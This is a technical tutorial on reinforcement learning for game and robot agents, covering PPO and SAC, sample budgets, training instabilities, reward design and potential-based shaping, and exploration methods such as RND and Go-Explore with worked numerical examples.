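Suppose an action has an advantage of 2. If the new policy makes it 20% more probable, the ratio is 1.2 and the action contributes 2.4. Making it 50% more probable still contributes 2.4, so this action gives no incentive to go further. If the advantage is −2, pushing the ratio below 0.8 gains nothing. But if an update has made that bad action 50% more probable, the minimum is the unclipped value of −3, and the full incentive to correct the mistake remains.

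Clipping removes the incentive to change an action's probability by a large amount, but large changes can still happen because updates for other actions alter the same network weights. Many implementations therefore also measure how far the new policy has moved from the old one, using the KL divergence, and make smaller updates when it exceeds a target such as 0.01.

### How SAC works

SAC stores its experience in a *replay buffer*, which often holds a million steps or more. Its critics estimate Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. In each round, the algorithm does the following.

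1. It takes an action and stores the observation, action, reward and next observation in the buffer.
2. It draws a random batch of stored steps, most of which come from earlier policies.
3. It computes a target for each step and moves two critics towards it.
4. It changes the policy to favour actions that the critics score highly, with a bonus for randomness.
5. It adjusts the size of that bonus.

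The target is

y = r + γ(1 − d) × [min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′|s′)]

where s′ is the next state, a′ is an action drawn afresh from the current policy, and π(a′|s′) is its probability. The value of d is 1 if the episode ended in a fall or finish and 0 otherwise. Q₁ and Q₂ are copies of the two critics that the algorithm changes slowly, so that the target does not jump whenever a critic does.

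The last term is a bonus for *entropy*, which measures how random the policy is. An improbable action has a strongly negative log-probability, so subtracting it rewards a policy that spreads its probability over many actions. The weight α (alpha) sets the size of the bonus, and the algorithm usually raises it when entropy falls below a chosen level. With a reward of 2, critic estimates of 100 and 104, α = 0.1 and a log-probability of −3, the target is 2 + 0.99 × (100 + 0.3), or about 101.3.

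This formula lets SAC reuse old data. A stored step records how the environment responded to an action, and that record remains true even after the policy changes. The current policy supplies the next action used in the target. But the target also contains the critics' predictions, so their errors can feed back into their training.

### Working out a sample budget

Before choosing an algorithm, a designer should measure how many steps the environment produces per second. EA SPORTS FC 25 reaches 120 frames a second with its graphics reduced. Five instances fit on one machine and together yield about 120 samples a second when the agent makes a decision every five frames, or 5.2 million samples in 12 hours. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid on a laptop with 660 million samples in 14.2 hours, or about 12,900 a second.

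| | Football game | Simulated humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per second | 120 | 12,900 |
| Samples in 12 hours | 5.2 million | 558 million |
| Time for 660 million samples | 64 days | 14.2 hours |
| PPO updates in 12 hours, at 49,152 samples each | about 105 | about 11,000 |

The last row uses Bora's batch, which came from 2,048 copies taking 24 steps each. At that batch size, there would be only about a hundred PPO updates, which are unlikely to train a goalkeeper. Smaller batches would allow more updates, but each would use noisier estimates.

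SAC learns more from one night's samples because it reuses them. Sestini and colleagues made one update for every new sample and drew 512 of the agent's own stored samples each time, so each sample was used in about 512 updates on average. Standard SAC still needed two to four days to train the goalkeeper, and the developers changed the training procedure to cut this to about 12 hours. The 5.2 million samples are also an upper limit. In the 2025 experiments, the goalkeeper trained for only 600,000 steps in 18 to 24 hours, so collecting data was not the only part of training that took time.

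The same company chose PPO for movement in Battlefield 6. The game runs on a server without graphics, up to 240 agents can train at once, and a run takes about two hours. The usual rule, which follows from these cases, is to use PPO where simulation is fast and SAC where it is slow.

Recent results suggest that the first half of that rule has exceptions. Kim and colleagues ran a modified SAC with 1,024 copies of the environment and only two large updates for every 1,024 new samples, so each sample was used in about four updates. On 15 simpler tasks, such as walking on four legs or moving objects with a gripper, it did only slightly better than PPO. On tasks with humanoids and many-fingered hands, it learned faster and scored higher. A real Unitree G1 humanoid walked on flat ground after about 20 minutes of training, compared with 3 hours for PPO, and climbed stairs after 4 hours instead of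 nearly 20.

The humanoid test used the same rewards for both methods, but the inventors of one method ran the comparison, and an equal effort to speed up PPO might narrow the gap. Seo and colleagues also trained humanoids faster with SAC than with PPO, though only after careful tuning. PPO remains the most common choice for large parallel simulations, according to *QTOP* (2026), and algorithms that reuse data still struggle there without modification. For a four-legged robot in a fast simulator, PPO is easier to start with. For a humanoid, a published SAC configuration is worth trying if training time is delaying the project.

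The time budget should cover the whole project, because the first reward function rarely works. Twenty attempts take nearly 12 days at 14 hours each, but fit into a working day at 20 minutes each.

### Difficulties during a run

#### Delayed credit

A goalkeeper agent's early step may decide a save two seconds later, after the agent has taken many other actions. The reward does not show which action mattered, so the algorithm has to learn this by comparing many episodes. It helps to log each part of the reward separately, because the delayed parts stay flat while the immediate ones improve.

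The usual remedies are a higher discount factor, fewer decisions per second, or intermediate rewards. The goalkeeper's discount factor of 0.997 gives a horizon of about 333 steps, slightly more than the 300-step limit on its episodes. Distant rewards also add noise, so a higher discount factor is not always better. In Seo and colleagues' tests, 0.97 worked well for following a commanded walking speed, where the reward comes almost immediately, while 0.99 was better for reproducing a dance.

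#### Data that shift with the policy

In ordinary machine learning, the training data stay the same. In reinforcement learning, a better policy reaches new situations on which the critic has not been trained, so the estimates that guide the policy's updates may be wrong. An update that is too large can take the agent into unfamiliar situations, where it collects poor data that make the next update worse. The typical sign is a jump in the KL divergence followed by a collapse in reward. Smaller updates, larger batches and a KL target all help.

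SAC's buffer reduces the effect of the shift by mixing old and new experience, but its size matters. A small buffer soon overwrites rare events, while a very large one fills the batches with clumsy behaviour from early training. Kim and colleagues found that performance improved as the buffer grew to 10 million steps. A buffer of 50 million steps slowed learning, although it could give slightly better final results.

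#### Critics that overestimate

Suppose ten actions are all worth 100, but the critic's estimates range from 95 to 105. The policy shifts towards the action estimated at 105, and SAC then includes that overestimate in the targets for earlier states. Repeated updates can compound the error, especially for actions that are rare in the replay buffer.

Overestimation shows up as a predicted return that keeps climbing while the measured return doesn't. The maximum reward also limits how high the return can be. If the reward never exceeds 2 per step and γ is 0.99, no return can exceed 2 / (1 − 0.99) = 200, apart from the entropy bonus, so a prediction of 500 must be wrong.

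Taking the lower of two critics' estimates, as the SAC target does, counteracts the error. *Layer normalisation* also helps, by keeping the signals inside the network within a standard range. Using both is not necessarily better than using one. With layer normalisation in place, Seo and colleagues got better results from the average of the two critics than from the minimum, perhaps because the minimum then made the estimates too low.

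#### Sensitivity to hyperparameters

*Hyperparameters* are the settings that a designer chooses before training, such as the discount factor and the size of each update. They interact, so a value that works in one project can fail in another. A straightforward version of Seo and colleagues' SAC was unstable on humanoids. One widely used implementation lets the spread of the random actions grow to about 7.4. Together with a large initial entropy weight α, this sometimes caused so much exploration that training broke down. The changes that made SAC stable included limiting the spread to 1 and starting α at 0.001.

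Training may be sensitive to the algorithm's settings if it fails soon after the designer moves working code to a new robot, or if its success depends on the random seed. The safest approach is to start from a complete published configuration for a similar task and change one setting at a time. Some algorithms need less tuning. Kim and colleagues used the same settings for all their parallel simulations except the discount factor, and found that five different targets for randomness led to similar final scores.

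#### Loss of plasticity

*Plasticity* is a network's ability to keep learning. During a long run, some units may become *dormant*, outputting almost nothing whatever the input, and then barely respond to further training. Other changes in the network can also reduce plasticity. The reward then levels off as it does in a local optimum, but a freshly initialised network trained on the same task does better.

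The share of dormant units is a useful warning sign to log. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), it rose in PPO networks over a series of changing tasks, and a variant that reset dormant units kept it near zero. An untrained network can also have many dormant units, so the rise matters more than the level. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues found in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the amount of random variation in PPO's actions also significantly affects plasticity.

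Researchers often study plasticity loss by switching tasks abruptly. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) reports that PPO gradually lost its ability to learn over 20 cycles of four miniature Atari games, and that a modified optimizer preserved this ability. A single robot task changes less abruptly, and *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that networks can stay plastic when the change is gradual. This favours small steps between curriculum stages.

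A more drastic remedy is to reset the whole network. Sestini and colleagues reset the goalkeeper's networks every 100,000 updates, then retrained them on the stored experience before play resumed. The reward dropped sharply at each reset, then recovered. Removing both the resets and the frequent updates they made possible hurt performance more than removing any other part of the method. But the full method did not beat ordinary SAC on every task. With 100,000 samples on standard simulated bodies, it scored 4,552 on a running robot, compared with 1,401 for SAC, but only 605 on a humanoid, compared with 2,059 for SAC.

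PPO can't recover from a full reset in the same way, because it has no stored experience to retrain from.

#### Forgetting

A network can also get worse at old behaviour as it learns new behaviour, because the same weights produce both. If training no longer includes an earlier situation, nothing corrects the decline. The reward on the current task keeps rising, so the designer will notice the decline only by continuing to test the earlier tasks.

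Sestini and colleagues retrained the goalkeeper on three situations it handled badly, one after another. Its success rate in the first situation rose from 28.4% to 77.6%, then fell to 70.4% and 69.0% as training moved to the second and third. Its success rate in the second rose to 60.4%, then fell to 49.2%. Over the whole process, its success rate in the original training scenarios fell only from 90.0% to 88.6%.

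These losses were small because half of every batch came from earlier experience, which is the usual remedy with SAC. PPO doesn't keep old experience, so the designer must keep some copies of the environment running the earlier tasks. Restarting training can cause the same loss. Saved networks often don't include the curriculum level, and when Bora resumed training, a humanoid that had practised at up to 1.7 metres per second went back to a limit of 1.0 and stayed there for 2,000 updates.

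## Writing the reward

The designer must decide how often the agent receives a reward. A *sparse reward* is given only for success, for example 1 for reaching a goal and 0 at every other step. A *dense reward* is given at every step, for example based on how much closer the agent has moved to the goal.

A sparse reward is easy to write and leaves little room for unintended behaviour, but an agent that never succeeds gets 0 whatever it does. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained PPO agents to cross a nine-by-nine grid to the opposite corner while seeing only the cells near them. When a wall with one gap divided the grid, all ten runs with a sparse reward learned the task. When the barrier was lava, which ends the episode on contact, final success averaged 76% and one run never learned. The trained agents rarely died. When they failed,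 they mostly ran out of time, usually without having found the gap.

A dense reward guides the agent from the start, but the designer has to define progress and may do it badly. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a language model wrote eight dense rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. After a million training steps on each, the policy trained with the best reward succeeded 89% of the time, and the one trained with the worst never succeeded. Even the obvious choice, distance to the goal, can trap an agent behind a wall. *Keeping Your Distance* (2019) notes that distance-based rewards often leave learning stuck in a local optimum.

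### A walking reward as a weighted sum

Walking has no single moment of success, so its rewards are usually dense. The standard form measures several qualities at each step, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, used this form to train a simulated MIT Humanoid to run. The main terms in one version were:

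| Purpose | Quantity at each step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Match the commanded speed | exp(−(speed error)² / 0.5) | 10 |
| Match the commanded turning rate | the same formula for the turning error | 5 |
| Stay upright | 1 when vertical, less as the body tilts | 5 |
| Keep the body at running height | 1 at 0.6 metres, less above or below | 2 |
| Save energy | sum of squared joint torques | −0.0001 |
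| Move smoothly | squared rate of change of the policy's output | −0.001 |
| Avoid falls and collisions | 1 if either ends the episode, otherwise 0 | −100 |

The exponential in the speed term is 1 when the speed is exactly right, 0.61 when it is off by half a metre per second and 0.14 when it is off by one metre per second.

The weights determine how much of one quality the agent should give up for another. Suppose the robot is running half a metre per second too slowly with a torque of 30 newton-metres in each of its ten joints, and needs 60 in each to reach the commanded speed. Speeding up raises the speed term by 3.9, from 6.1 to 10, and the torque penalty by 2.7, from 0.9 to 3.6, so the total reward increases by 1.2. If the designer doubles the torque weight, the penalty rises by 5.4 instead, and the robot earns more reward by staying slow.

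A reward term's weight is a poor measure of its importance. The torque weight is 100,000 times smaller than the speed weight, but squared torques reach the thousands. A heavier robot needs larger torques, so the same torque weight penalises it more. Comparing what each term contributes during a run is therefore more useful than comparing the weights.

A sum also lets a high score on one term make up for a low score on another. Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, tried to limit this on a simulated four-legged robot. Two language models proposed conditions such as "the tilt stays below this limit", and the researchers took the limits from recordings of existing expert controllers. The reward depended on the margin by which the robot met each condition, with related margins combined so that the worst counted most.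 With one version, the robot stayed upright and close to the commanded speed in every test from 0.3 to 2.1 metres per second, but it did not produce the requested gait at several of the lower speeds. No reward they compared was best on every measure. Some policies with perfect speed scores still made the robot bounce up and down at 0.3 metres per second and move its legs far too fast.

### Many terms or few

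Seo and colleagues say that rewards for humanoid robots often have 20 or more terms, and they argue for fewer than ten. Their walking reward covers speed and turning, foot height, a default posture, the angle and spacing of the feet, survival, an upright torso and smooth actions. They add a term only when the robot needs it.

The strongest argument for a short list of reward terms is that it is easier to tune. Trying three values for each of eight weights gives 6,561 combinations, while 20 weights give about 3.5 billion. No one tries them all, but more terms make it harder to tell which weight caused a fault. Automated design has the same difficulty. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that further rounds of revision helped less and less, probably because they mostly adjusted weights and seldom changed the structure of the reward.

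However, designers usually add a term because they saw a fault, such as the inverted knees that the posture term in ARC-RL guards against. Seo and colleagues also shape behavior outside the reward, using end conditions to discourage falls and mirrored training data to encourage a symmetrical walk. They trained two humanoid robots with their short reward, but their experiments compared learning algorithms and did not test short rewards against long ones. A sensible way to apply their advice is to begin with the task and the end conditions, then add one term for each fault that appears. The designer can drop any term whose removal makes no visible difference.

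### When penalties outweigh the task

Penalties that are reasonable on their own can add up to more than the reward for the task. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for walking at full speed but loses 0.6 for energy use and 0.6 for jerky movement. Walking would still earn 0.4 per step with either penalty alone, but with both it loses 0.2, so the robot does better by standing still, which earns 0.

The designer might then add a penalty of 0.3 per step for standing. Walking now earns more than standing, but both lose reward at every step, and a fall stops the losses by ending the episode. The table gives the returns for an episode of up to 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99. The falling robot stands for ten steps and then falls over without effort.

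| Reward | Standing | Walking | Falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed reward and both penalties | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Also a penalty for standing | −30 | −20 | −2.9 |
| Also a penalty of 10 for falling | −30 | −20 | −12 |
| 0.5 per step for staying up, in place of the fall penalty | 20 | 30 | 1.9 |

A fall penalty of 10 is too small here, because it would have to exceed about 19 to make walking the best choice. When an agent has learned to end episodes early, the training log shows an unusual combination of rising return and shorter episodes.

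The reward for staying up, often called an *alive reward*, solves this problem by making survival worth something. It doesn't solve the original problem, because it adds the same amount to standing and walking. It can also do harm in a task that should end. If an agent earns 0.5 per step for staying alive and 10 for reaching a goal five steps away, going straight to the goal returns about 12, while avoiding it for ever returns 50. Wang and colleagues warn that any bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes.

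The form of the speed term matters for the same reason. The exponential in Jeon's reward never falls below zero, so that term gives the robot no reason to end the episode, however badly it runs. A penalty on the speed error would also favour accurate running, but a robot that ran badly could reduce its total penalty by falling and ending the episode.

Penalties can keep a robot from learning to walk even when walking well would earn more than standing still. A robot early in training might earn 0.3 for its slow progress and lose 0.8 for its clumsy movements, so it learns to stand still before it learns to walk. Seo and colleagues start with small penalties and increase them as the robot stays up for longer. They report that this makes exploration considerably easier.

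### Bonuses that agents can collect in circles

*Reward shaping* means adding intermediate rewards to guide an agent towards a goal it would rarely reach by chance. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) describe an early failure in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, according to a passage from their paper quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It earned reward on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal, then rode away on the other half without being penalised.

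*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a second case, in which a football-playing robot received a reward for touching the ball, which seems a sensible first step towards playing well. As *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) retells it, the robot learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate rapidly. If every new touch earns a reward, many tiny touches earn more than one useful kick.

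A small example shows how large this effect can be. An agent is five steps from its goal. Each step towards the goal pays 1, each step away pays 0, and arrival pays another 10 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, going straight to the goal returns

(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴) + 10 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 4.9 + 9.6 = 14.5

Stepping forwards and backwards for ever returns

1 + 0 + 0.99² + 0 + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

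The agent therefore maximizes its return by never arriving. A time limit prevents this only if it is very short, because stepping back and forth earns more than the direct route after 33 steps. The designer could raise the arrival reward above about 47, but this threshold depends on the discount factor and rises to nearly 500 with γ = 0.999.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng and colleagues found a form of shaping that removes the profit from going in circles. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is higher in more promising states. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

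F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A potential is like height on a map: the agent gains by climbing and pays when it goes back down. To see the effect on a whole episode, discount each extra reward as the return does and write them out:

- first step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second step: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third step: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The first term in each line cancels the second term in the next. After T steps, only the two ends remain:

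total shaping = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). In an episode that never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches the same value, provided the potential is bounded. In both cases the total depends only on the starting state, which the agent's behaviour cannot change.

Suppose that, in the example, shaping replaces the reward of 1 for each step forward, and the potential is minus the distance to the goal. A step from distance 5 to distance 4 then gives a reward of 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04, and the step back gives 0.99 × (−5) + 4 = −0.95. The discounted shaping rewards add up to exactly 5 whether the agent repeats these two steps forever or goes straight to the goal. With the arrival reward included, going straight returns about 14.6, compared with 5 for going back and forth.

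Ng and colleagues proved that shaping of this form leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever the potential. They also proved that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to do so unless the designer knows more about the environment, though a particular bonus may still be harmless.

#### What the theorem leaves open

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy of the original reward, even if that reward is wrong. If the designer kept the reward of 1 for each step forward and added the shaping, the returns of both policies would rise by 5, and going back and forth would still earn more (55.3 versus 19.5).

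The shaping rewards add up to the same total for every behaviour only if the potential is zero at all true endings, including failures. Otherwise, an agent might gain by ending the episode in a state with high potential. At a time limit, however, the code should use the potential of the last state as usual.

Even when the potential of terminal states is correctly set to zero, shaping can mislead an agent early in training. If there is a pit beside the start of the example, falling into it immediately gives a shaping reward of 0 − (−5) = 5, while the best step towards the goal gives 1.04. The goal is still better over the whole episode, but the agent may not have discovered that yet. Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured this effect in the lava task, where 53.3% of early training episodes ended in lava when the potential was the straight-line distance to the goal, compared with 22.5% without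 shaping. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee safety during training, which matters if the agent is learning on a physical robot.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. With the straight-line potential, agents in the lava task did not learn detectably faster than without shaping. With a potential based on the shortest route through the gap, they learned faster and reached the goal in 93% of final tests. Klassen explains that the ideal potential is the value function of the best policy, since the agent would then have almost nothing left to learn. Designers don't have that function, but they can often estimate it. In one of Ng's grid worlds, each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds 80% of the time, so the value of a square eight moves from the goal is roughly −8 / 0.8 = −10.

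The form of the bonus mattered more than its speed. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar used the same straight-line distance but rewarded only progress, as in the bicycle experiment, all 20 runs failed and nearly every final test episode contained a loop. Shaping in the correct form sometimes failed too. In the wall task with a smaller field of view, three of ten runs with the shortest-route potential never learned, although every run without shaping did. These agents also looped. One possible cause was the small reward this potential gives an agent for standing still (0.05 per step at distance 5 in the example above). Reversing its sign did not solve the problem, and the cause remains unknown.

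On the MIT Humanoid, Jeon and colleagues compared ordinary bonuses for posture, height and symmetrical joints with potential-based versions of the same bonuses. The potential-based versions sped up learning only slightly, but they were much less sensitive to the choice of weights. To keep training stable, the researchers set γ to 1 in the shaping formula, which gives up the strict guarantee. In the five-step example, the same change would make going back and forth worth about 0.5 and going straight worth 14.5, so the loss is small there.

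The lower sensitivity makes sense, because an ordinary bonus of 5 per step for staying upright can add as much as 500 to the return when γ is 0.99, while a potential that ranges from 0 to 5 changes it by at most 5. For the same reason, a potential can't make the agent stay upright if the rest of the reward favours leaning. A designer who wants an upright posture for its own sake, and not just to help the agent learn to run, has to include it in the base reward.

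## Getting the agent to find the reward, and out of dead ends

Shaping can guide an agent to a distant goal, but only if the designer can define progress. Otherwise the agent must reach the goal at least once before it can learn from the reward. If success takes 20 correct choices in a row, with four options each time, an agent that picks at random succeeds about once in 4²⁰ attempts, or 1.1 trillion. At 12,900 steps a second, the speed of Bora's humanoid simulation, the first success would take about 54 years on average.

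*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) describes the same problem in an Atari game where the player collects treasure in a series of chambers with traps. To earn the first reward, a key, the character must climb down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. The chance of getting the key is the product of the chances of completing each of these five tasks, and random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps.

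### Adding randomness

The simplest remedy is *action noise*. The algorithm replaces some of the agent's actions with random ones or, on a robot, adds random numbers to the motor commands. SAC and many versions of PPO add an entropy bonus for the same purpose. Both methods take little compute and often work well with dense rewards. But in the 20-choice task, even the most random policy possible, which picks evenly among the four options, needs a trillion attempts.

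Randomness also makes it hard for the agent to follow a route it has partly learned. If a route needs 100 exact moves and noise has a 5% chance of spoiling each one, the agent completes it in only 0.6% of attempts. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues call this *derailment* in *First return, then explore* (2020). They also trained PPO to control a simulated robot arm, with a reward only for putting an object on a particular shelf. PPO never earned the reward in a billion frames of training.

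### Starting near the goal

Salimans and Chen avoided most of the search by starting episodes near the end of a recorded demonstration. At first the character stood right in front of the key and only had to jump. Once at least 20% of attempts matched the demonstrator's score from that point, the algorithm moved the start slightly earlier, and it repeated this until the agent could play from the beginning.

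In the 20-choice task, the agent would first practise only the last choice, which takes about four tries to get right. It would then start one choice earlier, with the last one already learned. If one success were enough to learn each choice, the whole sequence would take about 80 tries and at most 840 steps on average. Real agents need many more repetitions, but the number of steps grows with the square of the route's length instead of exponentially.

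The trained agent scored 74,500, more than the 71,500 in the demonstration. It collected extra diamonds and used a key that reappeared after a while, a feature the researchers did not know about. An agent trained only to copy would have had no reason to look for either. Copying has the advantage that the agent can always start from the beginning, whereas this method needs a simulator that can restore any saved state. Training also took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so the researchers could not repeat the run to check its reliability. The method worked much worse on some other games.

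Moving the start is one kind of *curriculum*, a sequence of training tasks that gets harder as the agent improves. A designer can also begin with slower walking speeds, flatter ground or weaker opponents. In the Montezuma experiments, advancing when the agent was ready, rather than on a fixed schedule, was crucial. The easier tasks must teach the skills required later, and a badly chosen test for promotion can let an agent advance without one of those skills.

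### Rewards for novelty

An *intrinsic reward* is a bonus that the training algorithm calculates from the agent's own experience, usually to encourage it to visit unfamiliar situations. The algorithm adds the bonus i to the task reward e, with a weight β:

rₜ = eₜ + β × iₜ

In a small grid, the bonus can be 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a square. Camera images and joint angles rarely repeat exactly, so counting them is of little use. A common alternative is to train a second network to predict what will happen next and use its error as the bonus:

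iₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here xₜ is the observation, aₜ the action, and φ a network that condenses an observation into a shorter list of numbers. The network f predicts that list for the next observation. Its error is usually large in new places and shrinks as the agent returns to them.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this bonus in a nine-room maze whose only reward was at a goal in the room furthest from the start. PPO never found the goal without the bonus, but with it usually learned to reach the goal every time. They also trained agents on the bonus alone. One got through more than 11 levels of Super Mario Bros., probably because game designers tend to put new scenery where they want players to go. In some other games, such agents scored worse than random play.

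The bonus can also change which behaviour earns the most reward. It does not generally have the potential-based form that Ng and colleagues proved safe, so the designer has to rely on the bonus fading as the agent learns.

### The noisy TV

A prediction-error bonus does not fade where the next observation is random. Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 however long the network trains. With a bonus weight of β = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, staying at the screen indefinitely gives a discounted return of 0.25. A goal worth 1 gives a smaller return if it is more than about 138 steps away, so the agent does better by watching the screen.

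Researchers call this the *noisy TV* problem. Burda and colleagues tested it by putting a television in their maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agents learned far more slowly, although some eventually reached the goal consistently with enough training.

One possible defence is to choose φ so that it keeps only what the agent can affect, which should remove static on a distant screen. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that this fails if the agent has a remote control, because the agent then causes the random changes.

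The source of noise can be much less obvious than a television. Atari researchers often use *sticky actions*, where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so that an agent can't succeed by memorising a fixed sequence. In Montezuma's Revenge, this also makes it hard to predict exactly when the character will cross into another room. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) found that an agent with a prediction-error bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. It averaged 400 points, while PPO with no bonus averaged 2,497.

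### What random network distillation changed

Burda and colleagues replaced the prediction task. *Random network distillation* (RND) uses a target network h, whose random weights never change, and a second network g that learns to reproduce its output:

iₜ = ‖g(xₜ₊₁) − h(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Both networks take as input an observation that has already arrived, so g does not have to predict the future. The same image always produces the same target, and g can represent that target because it has the same structure as h. The error should therefore be high mainly for observations unlike those in g's training data. The bonus at the boundary between the two rooms fades because both rooms become familiar, even though the crossing stays unpredictable.

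OpenAI announced RND in *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, which called the method immune to the noisy TV. Later tests contradict this. In a maze where the agent could watch a television at any time, *Beyond Surprise* (2023) found that RND's bonus was highest at the television, and RND alone did not beat PPO without a bonus. In another maze with a noisy screen, *Prioritized Generative Replay* (2024) reports scores of 7.3 for PPO and 8.2 for PPO with RND, a difference well within the variation between runs. A likely reason is that a screen that keeps producing new images keeps giving RND unfamiliar observations.

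Another approach is to reward the agent when its predictions improve. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) calculate the bonus by subtracting the prediction network's current error from an estimate of its error before the latest update. On pure static, the two errors are about equal, so the bonus is close to zero from early on. Their agents explored more of a noisy maze and scored higher on Atari games than agents trained with earlier bonuses. The method needs an extra network to estimate the old error, and they still describe the noisy TV as an open problem.

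A novelty bonus can encourage useless behaviour even without a television in the environment. After collecting the rewards it could reliably get, the RND agent in Montezuma's Revenge often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that the bonus stayed high because the agent rarely experienced such dangerous moments.

RND also struggled with long-term planning. The first level has four keys and six doors, each key opens only one door, and the final room lies behind two of the doors. The agent has to save two keys and give up the immediate rewards for opening easier doors, but the novelty bonus for doing so was too small.

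### Montezuma's Revenge from 2018 to 2026

RND trained for about two billion frames, or a year of continuous play, and averaged 8,152 points, above the human average of 4,753. It was the first method to beat that average without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. By early 2019, the best methods based on intrinsic rewards averaged about 11,500 points, according to *Go-Explore* (2019).

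Ecoffet and colleagues developed Go-Explore to address derailment and a second problem, *detachment*. Suppose an agent explores the first rooms of two corridors, then spends a long time in the left one. Its policy may lose the ability to get through the right one, and the familiar rooms at the entrance no longer offer a bonus to lead it back. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the states it has reached, grouping screens that look alike. It picks a promising state, restores the simulator to it and explores from there with random actions. Once it has found high-scoring routes, it trains a policy on them by moving the starting point backwards along them, much as Salimans and Chen did.

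On the shelf task where PPO had failed, Go-Explore found routes to all four shelves, and the trained policies succeeded in 99% of trials. A count-based bonus that grouped states in the same way found no reward, even with 50 times as much experience. The advantage therefore came from how the search used those groups, including the ability to return to a promising state without repeating the route.

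Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, also restore saved states but do not group screens. The agent takes random actions in many parallel copies of the game. When a copy loses a life, it jumps to the state of the surviving copy with the highest score, and RND's error breaks ties in favour of the less familiar state. If every copy in a group fails, they all return to earlier saved states. A second phase trains a policy on the best routes.

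The table gives average scores on Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions.

| Method | Score | Extra help during training |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,497 | none |
| PPO with RND | 8,152 | none |
| Salimans and Chen | 10,000 | a demonstration and saved states |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | saved states |
| Mhammedi and Cohan | 196,312 | saved states |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge | 1,731,645 | saved states, plus position, room, level and keys |

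Salimans and Chen's agent fell from 74,500 to 10,000 when they added sticky actions, which it had not met in training.

Mhammedi and Cohan also averaged 101,972 on Pitfall!, another game with very rare rewards, where RND scored −3. They describe their method as free of game-specific knowledge, but in Pitfall! they switched off the timer during the search and treated every penalty as a failure, and in Montezuma's Revenge they added a rule to stop the search from exploiting a bug. Each search used 400 million frames, about 77 days of play at 60 frames a second, and training the final policy took far more.

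The same method reached success rates of 95% to 100% on simulated robot-hand tasks such as opening a door and hammering a nail. The final policies used only images and a reward for success, although the search also had a small reward for first touching the right object. These results suggest that rare rewards are now much less of an obstacle when a simulator can save and restore states. A physical robot can't jump back to an earlier state, so it can use the resulting policy but can't run the search.

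Other recent work is narrower in scope or gives the agent extra information. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests its method only in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, where the maximum score is 400. *TopoExplore* (2026) reads the character's room, position and keys from the game's memory.

### The cheetah that ran on its back

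An agent that has found some reward can still get stuck in a local optimum. Irpan's HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane and earns reward for forward speed, learned to slide along on its back. The reward was sound, since running properly would have been faster and earned more.

Irpan offers a best guess at how this happened. Early in training, falling forward earned more reward than standing still, so the policy learned to fall every time. A burst of force then turned the fall into a flip, which earned slightly more. Once the robot always landed on its back, learning to wriggle forward took a smaller change than learning to get up and run.

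A hypothetical example shows why the early gain from sliding makes the behaviour hard to unlearn. Suppose the reward at each step equals the robot's speed in metres per second, and the robot slides at 2 metres per second. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, its return is 200. Getting up takes 50 steps with no reward. If the robot could then run at 5 metres per second, its return would be about 303. But a robot that has never practised running might manage only 0.5 metres per second, for a return of about 30. This is far below the 200 the critic has learned to predict, so the algorithm makes the attempt to stand less likely.

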